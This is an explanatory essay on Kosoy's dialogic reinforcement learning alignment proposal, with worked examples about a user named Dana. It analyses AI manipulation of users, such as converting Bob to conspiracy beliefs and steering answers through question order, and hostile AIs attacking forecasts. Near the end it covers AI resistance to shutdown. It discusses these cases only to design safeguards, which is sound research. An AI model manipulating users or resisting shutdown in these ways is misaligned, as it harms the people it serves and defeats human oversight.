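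To save effort, the AI and the user build a shared vocabulary. Once the user accepts the definition of a concept, later definitions can use that concept. Some definitions state a rule in F, while others give examples from which the AI generalizes. Kosoy would limit that generalization to a fairly narrow family of functions, because a broad family could include programs with goals of their own.

In an invented example, Dana's surgeon has offered to replace her knee on 1 June and needs a reply by 20 May. The AI handles her appointments, so it can accept or decline.

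1. The AI writes a question in F about how often a certain pattern will appear in the data from Dana's phone in the year after the operation. The pattern is a trip of 800 metres in under 20 minutes. The annotation explains that the AI is asking on how many days she expects to walk to the market.
2. The AI adds a second text that attacks the annotation. A bus ride, it points out, fits the pattern too. Dana rejects the annotation.
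3. The AI changes the formal definition to exclude vehicles, and Dana accepts the new version. They now share the term "market day".
4. Dana answers that she expects 200 market days with the operation. To the same question without the operation, she answers 120.
5. The AI uses the new term to ask how many market days she would give up to avoid the pain and risk of surgery. She says 60, so the operation looks better by 20 days.
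6. The AI asks for the smallest gain that would justify surgery, and she says 100 market days. The AI explains that this contradicts her previous answer. She thinks again and settles on 70 for both.

The expected gain of 80 market days exceeds 70, so the AI would accept the offer based on her answers so far. But it is still early May, and the AI doesn't need to accept yet.

### Questions from the user

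The user can also question the AI, which helps the user give better answers and keep track of the AI's plans. Dana asks whether the new knee will last. The AI translates this into F as the probability that she will need no second operation within 15 years. It gives one argument for the translation and one against it, which is that a knee can hurt for years without needing surgery. Dana rejects the translation and asks for one that covers pain. She accepts the next attempt, and the AI gives its best estimate. Some questions would require a formal proof, which the AI might fail to find.

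If Dana asks for a detailed description of a possible future, the answer may contain things that would corrupt her, such as propaganda written by a hostile AI in that future. Kosoy calls these infohazards. One remedy is to keep the answers small, since a single percentage has little room for propaganda. The other is to design the AI's prior so that the AI recognizes infohazards and can refuse or censor the answer and warn the user that one may be present. This allows more detailed answers, but it works only if the AI already understands a good deal about what corrupts people.

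### Quantilization

The AI's own questions are dangerous too. If it searched every possible question for the one with the best expected result, it might find one that changes what Dana wants or makes her say whatever suits the AI's plan.

Kosoy's safeguard is quantilization, a method that Jessica Taylor proposed as an alternative to picking the single best option. The AI starts from a trusted distribution of questions, for example the questions that people ordinarily ask each other. It ranks them by usefulness and then draws at random from the best fraction q, keeping the relative frequencies of the trusted distribution. Let m be the share of trusted questions that are manipulative. Even if every one of them ranks at the very top, they make up at most m/q of the fraction from which the AI draws, so

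P(manipulative) ≤ m/q

Suppose one trusted question in a billion is manipulative and q is 1/1,000. Then each question the AI asks has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being manipulative, and the chance that at least one of 10,000 questions is manipulative is at most 1 percent.

This works only if finding a useful question takes much less optimization than finding a malicious one, as Kosoy assumes. If one trusted question in 1,000 is useful, then q = 1/1,000 is selective enough to find it, while manipulative questions are a million times rarer. If one trusted question in 100,000 were manipulative, the bound would be 1 percent per question, and over 10,000 questions it would guarantee nothing. Nobody knows the real figure, which surely depends on the user and on the source of the trusted questions. Kosoy expects the margin to improve with time, because the AI learns what corrupts the user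 and can steer further away from it.

Repeated quantilization is also a problem. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, one reader said that quantilization seems safe as long as it amounts to a slightly lucky imitation of a human. The reader worried that repeated quantilization may produce an unaligned intelligence that picks human-like behaviours to serve its own purposes.

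The arithmetic supports the worry, because each draw can make an option up to 1/q times more likely than it was in the trusted distribution, and these factors multiply over a sequence. Suppose three innocent questions would manipulate Dana if asked in a particular order, and the trusted source would produce that sequence once in a trillion times. With q = 1/1,000 at every step, the AI could produce it up to once in 1,000 times. The 1 percent figure above covers only questions that are manipulative by themselves. If the AI instead drew a whole plan of questioning at once, the factor would stay at 1,000, and the sequence could come up at most once in a billion times.

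### Arguing against the annotation

A harmless question can still come with a deceitful annotation. To counter this, Kosoy borrows from debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. The AI has to write an attempted rebuttal of its own annotation, like the one about the bus ride.

She suggests that a Bayesian theory might justify this by treating arguments as evidence and one-sided arguments as selected evidence. For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads 90 percent of the time. Somebody who has flipped it many times mentions only eight heads. A listener who assumes there were no other flips will be 99 percent sure that the coin is biased. If an opponent then mentions eight tails from the same series, the odds that the coin is fair rise to more than 3,000 to 1.

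Nayebi (2026) observes in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* that debate depends critically on a correct and unbiased human judge. In dialogic reinforcement learning, the judge is the user, whom the AI might manipulate. The user has to answer a fairly narrow question, whether a sentence matches a formula, but can't read the formula.

### Acting before the answers are in

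The AI's physical actions also need a safeguard, so at first it follows a baseline policy, a default that the designer assumes is fairly safe, such as doing nothing or imitating a human. It departs from the baseline as it learns from the user's answers and from the results of its actions. To perform well, it has to find the best balance between learning by asking and by trying things out.

A DIRL agent stays safe by letting the advisor act when the agent is unsure. In dialogic reinforcement learning, the AI can act for itself from the start, but it needs the user to answer its questions. Human behaviour may still supply the baseline, but the protocol doesn't require the AI to delegate any actions.

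Kosoy wants to assume as little as possible about the user's competence, so the protocol allows for users who refuse to answer, change their answers or contradict themselves. If some questions have no answer, the designer can either assume that the other answers are enough or accept a weaker bound, which compares the AI with a policy that knows every answer the user could give. When answers change, the AI believes the later ones. When they conflict, it explains the conflict and asks the user to resolve it, as it did with Dana's 60 and 100. Because the user's beliefs have some regularity, the AI may also predict an answer instead of asking.

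Some actions can't wait for the user's final opinion. In Kosoy's commitment mechanism, the AI asks for a committed answer when it must commit to something irreversible, and not much earlier, so the user gets as much time to think as outside dangers allow. The AI also describes the Pareto frontier for the different possible answers, meaning the outcomes that can't be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. On 20 May it tells Dana that accepting should bring 80 more market days a year, but also a painful recovery and a change that no surgeon can reverse. If she declines, she avoids the recovery but may wait a year for another offer.

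The user can change even a committed answer. If they regret the operation in July, the AI can't give them the old knee back, so it can no longer achieve the best overall result. Kosoy then requires "subgame perfection", a game theory term that here means the AI makes the best of the situation after any irreversible mistake. Kosoy later found that the AI wouldn't need the commitment mechanism if it used the user's expectations about how their own beliefs will improve.

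### A universe in which everything is wrong

All these safeguards rest on assumptions in the AI's prior, so Kosoy suggested a variant for when those assumptions fail. The designer gives a small probability to "universe W", in which all the usual assumptions are wrong and shutting down is worth far more than anything else. The prior also includes the assumption that the user understands the question "W?" perfectly, without any annotation.

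The AI shuts down without being asked, once it assigns a high enough probability to the user answering yes to "W?" at some future point when the user is uncorrupted. The threshold depends on the stakes. If shutting down gains 99 times as much in universe W as it loses elsewhere, the AI should shut down once the probability of W passes 1 percent. The prior probability of W has to be below this threshold, or the AI would never start working.

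Kosoy would have the prior favour shutdown in corrupt futures as well, because the AI might otherwise conclude that most futures are corrupt and that the user's answers in them don't count. The AI also judges W by simplicity, like its other hypotheses. If it notices a striking pattern that contradicts its built-in assumptions, W becomes more probable and the AI shuts down, even if nobody has complained.

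Kosoy admits that this doesn't help if the user would recognize the problem only after a catastrophe, such as the AI releasing malign programs. She would prefer an AI that undoes everything it has done and then shuts down, but it is hard to specify what "undo" means. In her view, the variant hardens a system that should already be close to safe, and in any scheme that relies on people correcting an AI, the correction can come too late.

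### A small game of queries

Kosoy did not prove a regret bound for the full protocol. To get the theory started, she posed a much smaller problem. There is a set A of actions, a set Q of queries and a set N of annotations. A world specifies a reward between 0 and 1 for each action and labels each pair of a query and an annotation as good, bad or ugly:

worlds = [0, 1]^A × {good, bad, ugly}^(Q × N)

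A hypothesis is a probability distribution over worlds. One hypothesis, h*, represents the user's beliefs, and the agent knows only a prior over which one it is. In each round the agent takes an action or makes an annotated query. An action earns its reward and ends the game. Each query stands for a fixed quantity, and a good query returns the expected value of that quantity under h*. A bad query returns nothing, and an ugly one ends the game with a reward of zero. The task is to find assumptions under which some algorithm needs few queries and earns nearly as much expected reward under h* as an agent that knew h* from the start. Kosoy also asked for proofs of limits that no algorithm can beat.

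Suppose the user expects either 0.9 from one action and 0.2 from another, or the reverse, and the agent thinks both cases equally likely. An agent that guesses which action is better gets 0.55 on average. If it asks what the user expects from the first action and gets an answer, it can get 0.9. If the query is ugly with probability p and otherwise good, asking is better than guessing when 0.9(1 − p) exceeds 0.55, so the agent should accept a risk of up to about 39 percent. But suppose the query has ten possible annotations, one good and nine ugly, and the agent can't tell which is which. Asking then yields only 0.09 on average, and no algorithm can do better than guessing the action. Any useful theorem therefore needs an assumption that makes safe annotations easy to find. The full protocol uses quantilization for this purpose.

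Kosoy does not seem to have published a solution to the query game. Neither the follow-up work listed with *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* nor Kosoy's later papers contain one.

### Theorems about learning through language

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) prove results about a neighbouring problem, in which the agent never sees its reward. At each step it takes an action and reads a comment on that action. A hypothesis is a text that determines both the rewards and the comments, and the true hypothesis must be among the candidates. The agent can work out the rewards under any hypothesis and measure how badly a hypothesis conflicts with a comment. The comments must be unbiased, meaning that on average no hypothesis conflicts with them less than the true one does.

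How fast the agent learns depends on how much the comments reveal. Xu and colleagues measure this with the "transfer eluder dimension", roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the comments on earlier actions always leave the next action's reward uncertain. In one of their examples, the agent has to find a hidden solution of several steps. With five steps and ten options for each, the dimension is 100,000, ignoring constants, if the agent learns only whether the whole solution is right. It falls to 50 if the comment identifies the first mistake, to 5 if it also corrects that mistake, and to 1 if it gives the full solution.

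Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that fits the comments so far. If one action is best under all of them, the agent takes it. Otherwise it takes the best action under the hypothesis with the highest achievable reward. Over T steps, its total regret grows no faster than T^(3/4) times the square root of the dimension, ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the hypothesis set. In the games Battleship and Minesweeper, a version built on a language model got more reward than the same model did when it reasoned to a single guess and acted on it.

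These results support the idea that language can teach an agent much faster than reward. But the problem has no changing state and therefore no traps. An agent that acts on its most promising hypothesis would press a button at the two-button panel, where the first press is final, without knowing whether it was the right one. The agent also receives comments on what it has done instead of choosing questions, and nothing it does can manipulate the commenter. Finally, the agent is assumed to be able to relate language to hypotheses reliably already, which Kosoy's annotations are supposed to achieve.

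Nayebi asks how much communication agreement requires. N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives until, for each objective, any two of them have expectations within ε of each other with high probability. They may start from different priors. Nayebi proves that in some cases every possible protocol needs at least a constant times

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. With one user and one AI, doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.001 triples it. For a natural class of protocols in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually, the minimum also grows with the number of possible states of the world, multiplied by the distance between the agents' priors. Agents with unlimited computing power can always reach agreement in the end. For agents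 with limited computing power, Nayebi's protocol may take a time that grows exponentially with the number of states.

Nayebi's bounds don't apply directly to dialogic reinforcement learning. Nayebi's agents exchange numbers, take no actions, face no traps and never have to explain a formula in ordinary language. They also have to converge on each other's expectations, whereas Kosoy's AI only has to learn the user's, and only as far as they affect its decisions. Still, the bounds suggest that an AI can't ask about a vast number of unrelated values one at a time. Nayebi recommends working with fewer objectives. Kosoy's protocol would have to rely on the user's beliefs being regular enough for the AI to predict many answers from a few.

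### Too many parts

A reader of Kosoy's description complained that the design has very many parts, and hoped for a proof that it is the universal answer to some formal question, which might be simpler than the design.

Kosoy wasn't sure that such a simplification exists. Alignment involves many aspects of the world, and a theory that derived everything from a simple core might have to explain human civilization and its evolution, at least in the abstract. But she traced most of the parts to assumptions about the user. The AI holds a dialogue because it treats the user as a "linguistic agent", and she thought it plausible that only such agents have values definite enough to extend to unfamiliar situations. The protocol uses quantilization, debate and censorship because a small fraction of possible inputs can manipulate the user. The AI tolerates contradictions and asks for commitments because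 users have limited access to their own beliefs and values. It translates because it doesn't know in advance how the user's language works. The baseline policy and part of the need for quantilization come from the assumption that the world is safe enough in the short term but dangerous in the long term.

Her reply shows that the parts aren't arbitrary. It also shows how much a complete proof would need, because all the assumptions would have to hold at once, and each is a claim about people or the world that could be false.

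### What the user doesn't know

Another objection is that the user's ignorance may limit the AI. If the AI does what is best according to the user's beliefs, and the user can hold only crude models of the world in mind, the AI might never use better ones.

Part of the answer is that the AI only starts from the user's beliefs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that an AI with more evidence than the user can reach better conclusions from the same starting point. Kosoy proposed Turing reinforcement learning to address the limits of the user's computing power. In this setting, the AI can run any program and observe the output, as well as act in the outside world. The user's beliefs may then refer to computations that the user could never carry out. For example, a user may believe that the weather follows certain equations without being able to solve them. The AI can adopt this belief,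 solve the equations and act on the forecast.

Such an AI can also prepare for situations before it meets them. Suppose the environment depends on the output of a short program that takes an hour to run, and the AI usually has a minute to decide. A much longer program gives the same output in a second. The AI can identify the short program from relatively few observations, because simple hypotheses start with a higher probability, but it would need many more to identify the long one. In its spare time, it can run both programs on many inputs and learn that they agree. It can then use the fast program to predict the environment within its minute. Kosoy hoped to prove that such an AI needs outside observations only in proportion to the complexity of the physical hypothesis, and can learn the mathematical part by running programs.

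By 2023 she had renamed these AIs "metacognitive agents", because the phrase "reinforcement learning" suggests an environment without traps. The approach assumes that the AI can run most programs without irreversible harm. Exceptions include a program that exploits a flaw in the hardware, or one that simulates a malign agent which then escapes the simulation.

In his essay, Byrnes also expects powerful AIs to improve their picture of the world by planning and by choosing what to think about, and he expects that this thinking can itself go wrong in dangerous ways. Designers would then have to rule out those failures before they could prove any regret bound, so they couldn't use the bound to rule them out. Kosoy replied that she makes no strong claims about what happens inside the algorithm, and that a Bayesian regret bound is a standard for it to meet. This answers the objection that her theory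 applies only to AIs that reason in a Bayesian way, but it doesn't explain how anyone would prove that an AI of the kind Byrnes describes meets the standard.

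## Dialogue with a user who changes their mind

When a user gives a new answer to an old question, the AI in the dialogue protocol believes the later one. This makes sense if the user has learned something in between. Suppose Dana says on Monday that a knee operation has an 80 percent chance of helping her, then sees an X-ray and lowers the figure to 40 percent. A single prior can explain both answers. But if she lowers it on Tuesday without having learned anything new, no single prior can, because a Bayesian changes her beliefs only in response to evidence. Her Monday beliefs favour accepting the operation and her Tuesday beliefs favour declining it, so a subjective regret bound has no single best policy to measure the AI against.

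Treating one version of the user as the authority also causes problems. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight objectives for an AI whose user's preferences, beliefs or emotions may change, and found flaws in all of them. In their main example, an AI can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by showing them to him. Bob scores the first exposure at −100 before he is converted, and each later one at +100 afterwards. If the AI maximizes the final Bob's evaluation, it should convert him even if it has only one step. If it adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, converting him gives a higher total from the third step onwards. If it always uses the initial Bob's preferences, it leaves a sceptical Bob alone, but if Bob starts as a believer, it keeps him one and reconverts him if he ever stops believing.

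### A separate player for every moment

Kosoy's repair grew out of an idea about dynamically inconsistent preferences, which change over time so that a person's later self undoes the earlier self's plans. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice tells her AI to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order some. Kosoy suggested giving such a person a different reward function in every state of the world and treating the states as players in a game, where each player controls the action taken in its own state. A delegative version would have an advisor who follows the current state's reward function. She thought this was a more elegant model of corruption than the scale she had used in DIRL.

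For dialogic reinforcement learning, she extended the idea to cover beliefs as well as preferences. Each history, meaning everything the AI has done and observed up to some point, has its own player, who chooses the AI's next action and judges the whole future by the user's beliefs and values at that point. Dana on Monday and Dana on Tuesday are therefore different players. The standard for the AI is an equilibrium of this game, a policy under which no player could do better by changing only their own action.

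Let V_h be the value that the player at history h expects if the AI follows the equilibrium. Let Q_h(a) be the value that the same player expects if the AI takes action a now and follows the equilibrium afterwards. The Bellman error of the action is

error = V_h − Q_h(a)

Regret is the sum of these errors over the histories that actually occur. An AI that follows the equilibrium has zero regret.

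With a single consistent user, this agrees with the ordinary definition of regret. Suppose the best plan is worth 10, the AI's first action leaves at most 8 within reach, and its second leaves at most 7. The errors are 2 and 1, which add up to the 3 that the AI lost compared with the best plan. Kosoy notes that the new regret equals the old subjective regret both for a user who updates by Bayes' theorem on the AI's observations and for one who never updates. To get an average regret, she takes the expectation over an "ur-prior", the AI's own starting beliefs about the world and the user. In general, the AI doesn't have to start by assuming that the user's beliefs are calibrated.

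The definition is incomplete when the players disagree. Suppose each day's Dana loses 2 points if she is woken early for a walk, but values all future early walks at 3 points in total. She gets up if she expects the walks to continue only as long as she never skips one, and stays in bed if she expects no future walks whatever she does today. Both patterns are equilibria, and Kosoy's outline doesn't say which sets the standard. Kosoy points out that this problem disappears when all the players share the same values, because the equilibrium condition then guarantees the best overall result.

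### Waiting until tomorrow

Suppose Dana must choose between accepting the operation (A) and declining it (B). The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. Today she thinks A has a 60 percent chance of being right. Tomorrow she will talk to her sister, who has had the same operation, and she expects to have a 90 percent chance of choosing correctly after that. Waiting reduces her payoff by 0.1, because the surgeon's better dates are filling up.

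By today's beliefs, accepting now is worth 0.6 and waiting is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the AI waits. If it accepted today, its Bellman error would be 0.2, even if A later proved to be right. If the penalty for waiting were 0.4, waiting would be worth only 0.5, and the AI would accept today. The two options are equally good when the penalty is 0.3.

If the AI waits, its decision is judged by what Dana believes tomorrow. Suppose she is now 95 percent sure that B is right. Declining has no error, while accepting because she leaned that way on Monday would have an error of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. But if waiting would have caused a large loss and the AI had already accepted, her change of mind would add no regret to that decision, because it is judged by what she believed when the AI acted.

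The AI therefore no longer needs the commitment mechanism, in which it asked for a binding answer just before an irreversible step. The user's beliefs about how their own judgment will develop determine how long to wait. The AI may also predict tomorrow's beliefs by updating today's beliefs on what it has observed. If the sister has already written a long message about her recovery, the AI might be able to give Dana an 85 percent chance of the right choice today, which is better than the 0.8 she gets by waiting.

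All these figures are Dana's. If she wrongly believes that she will judge better tomorrow, the AI may still wait, unless its observations would change that belief.

### Learning what one wants and coming to want something else

The user may also be unsure of their own values. Each player has a separate reward function, and the user has beliefs about all of them, including the current one. This lets Kosoy distinguish legitimate changes, in which the user's beliefs about their reward function improve, from illegitimate ones, in which the reward function itself changes.

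Dana's talk with her sister is of the first kind if it helps her find out how much she minds pain. Suppose instead that tomorrow she would see an advertisement that makes her want B, whether or not B serves what she cares about today. Dana currently thinks B has a 40 percent chance of being right, so waiting and seeing the advertisement is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to her. The AI should accept today, or keep the advertisement away from her and wait. In both cases, an observer might see only that Dana preferred A on Monday and B on Tuesday. The equilibrium policy gives the AI a reason to bring about the first kind of change and prevent the second.

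It also removes the AI's reason to convert Bob. The sceptical Bob judges every future exposure by his own values, so he gives no weight to the converted Bob's later enthusiasm. But if the AI meets Bob when he is already a believer, the player in charge is a Bob who wants to stay as he is, and the equilibrium entrenches his state just as the initial-preference objective does. This could be prevented only if Bob believes he might be mistaken about what he values, which would give the AI a reason to help him find out.

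Carroll and colleagues show that the same influence can seem desirable or undesirable depending on the story told about the same mathematical model, so the formal structure may not determine which changes are legitimate. Kosoy's model has more structure than theirs because it separates the reward function from the user's beliefs about it. But someone still has to decide which of Dana's changes are changes in her beliefs and which are changes in her reward function. If she becomes a parent and cares less about her career, she may have discovered something about what she already valued, or her values may have changed. Her behaviour fits both descriptions, and she may have no opinion about which is true.

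Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that avoids drawing the line. It allows the AI to influence the user only if the result scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the user could come to have. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. Kosoy's criterion permits more help, but it requires trusting the user's current view of their own values.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies real chatbots, uses a different test. Its guidelines for classifying conversations count a change as value distortion only if the user links their regret or discomfort to something the AI said or did. Under these guidelines, users who push back, reach a position that fits their deeper commitments and describe it as their own decision show signs of legitimate development. Because this test relies on the later self feeling talked into something, it misses any manipulation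 thorough enough to leave no regret. Kosoy's test relies on the earlier self, so it can catch such manipulation, but it can also block a change that the person would have been glad of.

The AI's questions may cause such changes. According to *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), interacting with language models temporarily shifts people's value priorities towards a personal focus. The user who finishes a long dialogue may therefore be a different player from the one who began it. An AI that follows the equilibrium would have to treat that shift as a drawback of asking questions.

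### Attacks from the future

Some alignment proposals rely on a forecast of what the user would write after thinking about a problem for a long time. Kosoy understood iterated distillation and amplification, in which an AI learns from people assisted by earlier versions of itself, to involve such forecasts. In some possible futures, a hostile AI exists by the time the user finishes writing and has replaced the user's conclusions with text designed to take control of the AI that reads the forecast. The attack may even bring about the future in which the hostile AI exists. A forecaster can prevent this by predicting what would have happened if nobody had made the forecast, but a hostile AI that arose for unrelated reasons could still exploit the forecast.

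Splitting the work into many short forecasts makes each one safer, because a hostile AI is less likely to appear in a day than in a year. Suppose the chance of one appearing within a year is 1 percent, spread evenly over the days. A forecast of one day's work then has about a 27 in a million chance of containing an attack. But if 10,000 such forecasts are drawn independently, the chance that at least one contains an attack is still about 24 percent.

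An AI that follows Kosoy's equilibrium may also forecast the user's later beliefs, but it relies on them only as far as the present user trusts them. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a salesman will call tomorrow and talk her into the wrong choice. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.53, so accepting now, which is worth 0.6, is better. If the AI can screen her calls and doing so reduces the value by 0.05, screening and waiting are worth 0.75, so the AI does that. The same calculation applies if the caller is a hostile AI.

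The protection covers only dangers the user is aware of. If Dana has never imagined that anyone could manipulate her through a forecast, her beliefs give the AI no reason to guard against it. That may be acceptable for dangers that a user can recognize once described, since the AI can ask about them. The protection is weaker against attacks that nobody has thought of.

### What the user thinks the AI could do

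To compare actions, the AI needs the user's beliefs about what would happen if it did one thing or another. It isn't obvious what those beliefs mean. From Dana's point of view, the AI is a machine that someone programmed, and whatever it does is part of what happens in the world. Kosoy's answer is that there must be some sense, meaningful to the user, in which the user selects the AI's policy. Choosing the policy is then the user's action, and everything the AI does and observes is part of the outcome. The user's beliefs take the form

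σ : policies → probability distributions over futures

This differs from an ordinary model of an environment because the future may depend on the AI's whole policy, not only on the actions it has taken so far. Other people may read the program, or guess how it works, and respond before it acts.

Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows the difference. An agent may take box B alone or both boxes, A and B. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only B, and is empty otherwise. A user who chooses the agent's program wants one that takes only B, but an AI that treats the contents as already fixed will reason that taking both always adds $1,000.

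Kosoy turns the user's beliefs into an infra-Bayesian partial hypothesis, in which an imaginary opponent called Murphy brings about the worst case.

1. Murphy guesses the AI's policy.
2. The world behaves as the user believes it would if the AI had that policy.
3. If the AI ever does something that contradicts the guess, it enters "Nirvana", a state with the maximal reward forever.

The AI's results in Newcomb's problem are then as follows.

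| | Murphy guesses "only B" | Murphy guesses "both" |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes only B | $1,000,000 | Nirvana |
| AI takes both | Nirvana | $1,000 |

Murphy wants the AI to do badly, so he never makes a guess that would send it to Nirvana. The AI can therefore count on $1,000,000 if it takes only B and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes only B, as the user would want. Nirvana is there only to make wrong guesses useless to Murphy.

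The AI also inherits the user's view of when the choice takes place. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin. On heads he asks the AI for $100, and on tails he pays it $10,000, but only if he predicted that it would have paid on heads. A program that pays on heads gains $4,950 on average, although paying after the coin has landed heads just loses $100. If the user thinks of the choice as made before the toss, the AI will pay.

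Extending the construction to an AI that acts at random requires statistical tests with a range of thresholds, because a single action can't refute a guess about the AI's probabilities. In a second extension, the user's own beliefs are only partial, and Murphy first picks σ from the set that the user considers possible. Either the user can handle the translation by learning what the AI's questions mean, or the AI can handle it by phrasing them in terms of the user's choice of policy.

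### Objections to Nirvana

One reader found the device distasteful, as proofs by contradiction can be, and suspected that almost everything worth doing with it could be done without it. Kosoy wasn't sure she liked it either, but thought it "doesn't seem that bad" and was interested in any solution that avoided it.

Another reader had made a more specific objection when Kosoy first applied the method to Newcomb's problem. The problem already defines what happens if the predictor is wrong, since an agent that takes only B when the predictor expected it to take both gets nothing. A model that replaces that zero payoff with an enormous reward seems to describe a different problem. Kosoy answered that one should judge the agent by its behaviour. An agent that meets the problem repeatedly learns to collect the $1,000,000, whatever it believes about events that never happen. In her view, such counterfactuals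 have no meaning independent of the observer. If the predictor does make mistakes, the agent can model it as a perfect predictor with random noise added, and then assigns the correct reward to the mistakes it might observe.

A later version of the theory, in *formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism*, does without Nirvana. An action that contradicts the guessed policy leads to a logical contradiction, and that branch of the future ends. The probabilities of the remaining futures may then add up to less than 1. Murphy tries to maximize the agent's expected loss, and the missing probability contributes no loss, so he still gains nothing from a wrong guess and the incentives stay much the same.

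The same post gives a condition, called pseudocausality, under which the method works. The condition fails if some inferior policy differs from the best policy only in situations that never arise under the inferior one. When the condition holds, a policy that is optimal in the model over a long enough run is also optimal in the original problem.

It fails in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if he expects the agent to take B alone on seeing it full. Murphy can guess that the agent would take both boxes. Box B is then empty, so the agent never sees it full and cannot contradict the guess. The agent gets at most $1,000 whatever it would have done with a full box, so under the model it has no reason to be an agent that would take B alone.

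A little noise fixes this if the agent faces the problem often. Suppose the predictor fills B by mistake 1 percent of the time. In each round, an agent that would take only B has a 1 percent chance of proving Murphy's guess wrong. The chance that the guess has not been proven wrong is about 37 percent after 100 rounds and less than 1 percent after 500.

The failure matters for a user's AI because trust often works like the transparent boxes. A clinic might reserve an operating slot only if it expects the AI not to cancel for a better offer. If it expects a cancellation, the AI never gets to show that it would have kept its word. Real clinics make mistakes, which helps with routine bookings but not much with a decision that comes up only once.

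### Answers that depend on the order of the questions

In her outline, Kosoy defines the new regret and argues informally for its advantages, but she doesn't prove that any algorithm keeps it low. Such a proof would need to assume that the user's beliefs change slowly enough to be learned, so that each answer isn't out of date by the next question.

Kosoy admitted that even this is probably unrealistic. People's beliefs need not be coherent even over a short time, and their answers to many pairs of ordinary, harmless questions depend on which is asked first. She replied that if a user's beliefs are incoherent enough to allow several equally plausible interpretations, learning any one of them should be good enough. The model would need to be more general, but she did not expect the learning problem to become much harder.

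This is plausible as long as the AI gains nothing by learning one interpretation rather than another. Suppose Dana estimates the operation's chance of success at 70 percent if the AI first asks about her walks, and at 45 percent if it first asks about the pain. Either figure may be a fair reading of what she thinks, but they could lead to opposite decisions, and the AI chooses which question comes first. Quantilization filters out rare manipulative questions, but both of these are common, so it wouldn't remove them. An AI that picks whichever reading is easier to satisfy would be steering her without asking anything improper. The reply therefore seems to need a further rule that the AI must choose an interpretation without considering how well it would score under it.

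The repair also still requires realizability, because the AI can follow the equilibrium only if its prior contains an accurate model of the user's changing beliefs. If those beliefs are too complex for the prior to include, the regret bound guarantees nothing, though the AI may still learn parts of them and act on what it has learned. Kosoy worried about an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but without a good enough model of the user to avoid causing one. She therefore proposed a second requirement, which limits the damage the AI can do even when its model of the user is wrong.

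## The requirement to do no worse than the user would

The regret bound for the dialogue protocol is not robust to what Kosoy called "scaling down". The bound seems right for an AI that can model the user accurately, but a weaker AI may fail to infer that it should hold back.

No algorithm can learn to perform well in every possible world. Kosoy therefore set a weaker requirement, that the AI must not fail catastrophically in any world that meets a few basic assumptions, even if its model of the user is poor. The assumptions are those of the dialogue protocol, including that the baseline policy is fairly safe, most questions are harmless and people's beliefs don't change too fast. The regret bound remains a separate requirement, because avoiding harm doesn't ensure that the AI is useful.

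### Dangerousness

To say what counts as a catastrophic failure, Kosoy picks an event S that the AI could observe, such as the arrival of a software update, and compares two policies. One follows the baseline until S happens and the other follows the AI's learning algorithm until S happens. From then on, both follow the best policy by the user's own beliefs and values. The S-dangerousness of the learning algorithm is

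D(S) = EU(baseline until S, then best) − EU(learning algorithm until S, then best)

where EU is expected utility. If D(S) is zero or negative, running the AI until S does no harm compared with the baseline. Kosoy wants D(S) to be small for every S.

The switch at S is meant to catch a kind of damage that a simple comparison misses. Suppose an AI looks after Dana's files, and the baseline is to leave them alone. The AI deletes the old scans of her knee, which frees storage worth 1 point a year to her. Each year is otherwise worth 50 points to her. Over ten years the baseline gives 500 points and the AI's policy gives 510, so the deletion looks like a small improvement.

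Now let S be an update that switches the AI to the best policy after five years. With the scans, the updated AI could plan a treatment that makes each remaining year worth 80 points, but without them it can only reach 60. The baseline followed by the best policy gives 5 × 50 + 5 × 80 = 650 points, and the learning algorithm followed by the best policy gives 5 × 51 + 5 × 60 = 555. The S-dangerousness is the difference, 95, because the AI destroyed an opportunity that only a better AI could have used.

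Dangerousness can also be calculated step by step, as the expected sum of the Bellman errors before S, measured against the policy that follows the baseline until S. In the example, all 95 points come from the deletion step. This version also works for a user who changes their mind, because each error can be calculated with the beliefs and values the user holds at that step.

One reader thought the idea was close or even identical to attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue various other goals. Kosoy saw some similarity but said that attainable utility preservation is a specific way of modifying a learning algorithm, while a bound on dangerousness is a condition that any algorithm may or may not meet. Both take lost opportunities into account, and a penalty of this type might well have saved Dana's scans, but only if one of the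 chosen goals happened to depend on them. Dangerousness instead measures the loss by Dana's own beliefs and values.

### An attempt to shut the AI down

Kosoy considers three ways the AI could respond if the user tries to switch it off. It can comply, which is the baseline. It can resist defensively, preventing the shutdown without causing irreversible damage. Or it can resist offensively, stopping the attempt by doing something irreversible to the user.

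Suppose that, according to Dana's stated beliefs, each day of delay loses 1 point and offensive resistance would lose 1,000. If the AI's dangerousness can't exceed 5, it can hold out for at most five days, and the probability that it resists offensively can't exceed 0.5 percent. An AI with low dangerousness would therefore resist briefly at most, then comply. Kosoy contrasted this with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a robot learns the human's reward, but with no guarantees when the robot's prior contains no accurate model of the human.

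She mentioned shutdown mainly to connect the idea to ones readers already knew. Her own motivation for the bound was to formalize the condition that running the AI won't make things worse than not running it.

### Whether an AI could meet the bound

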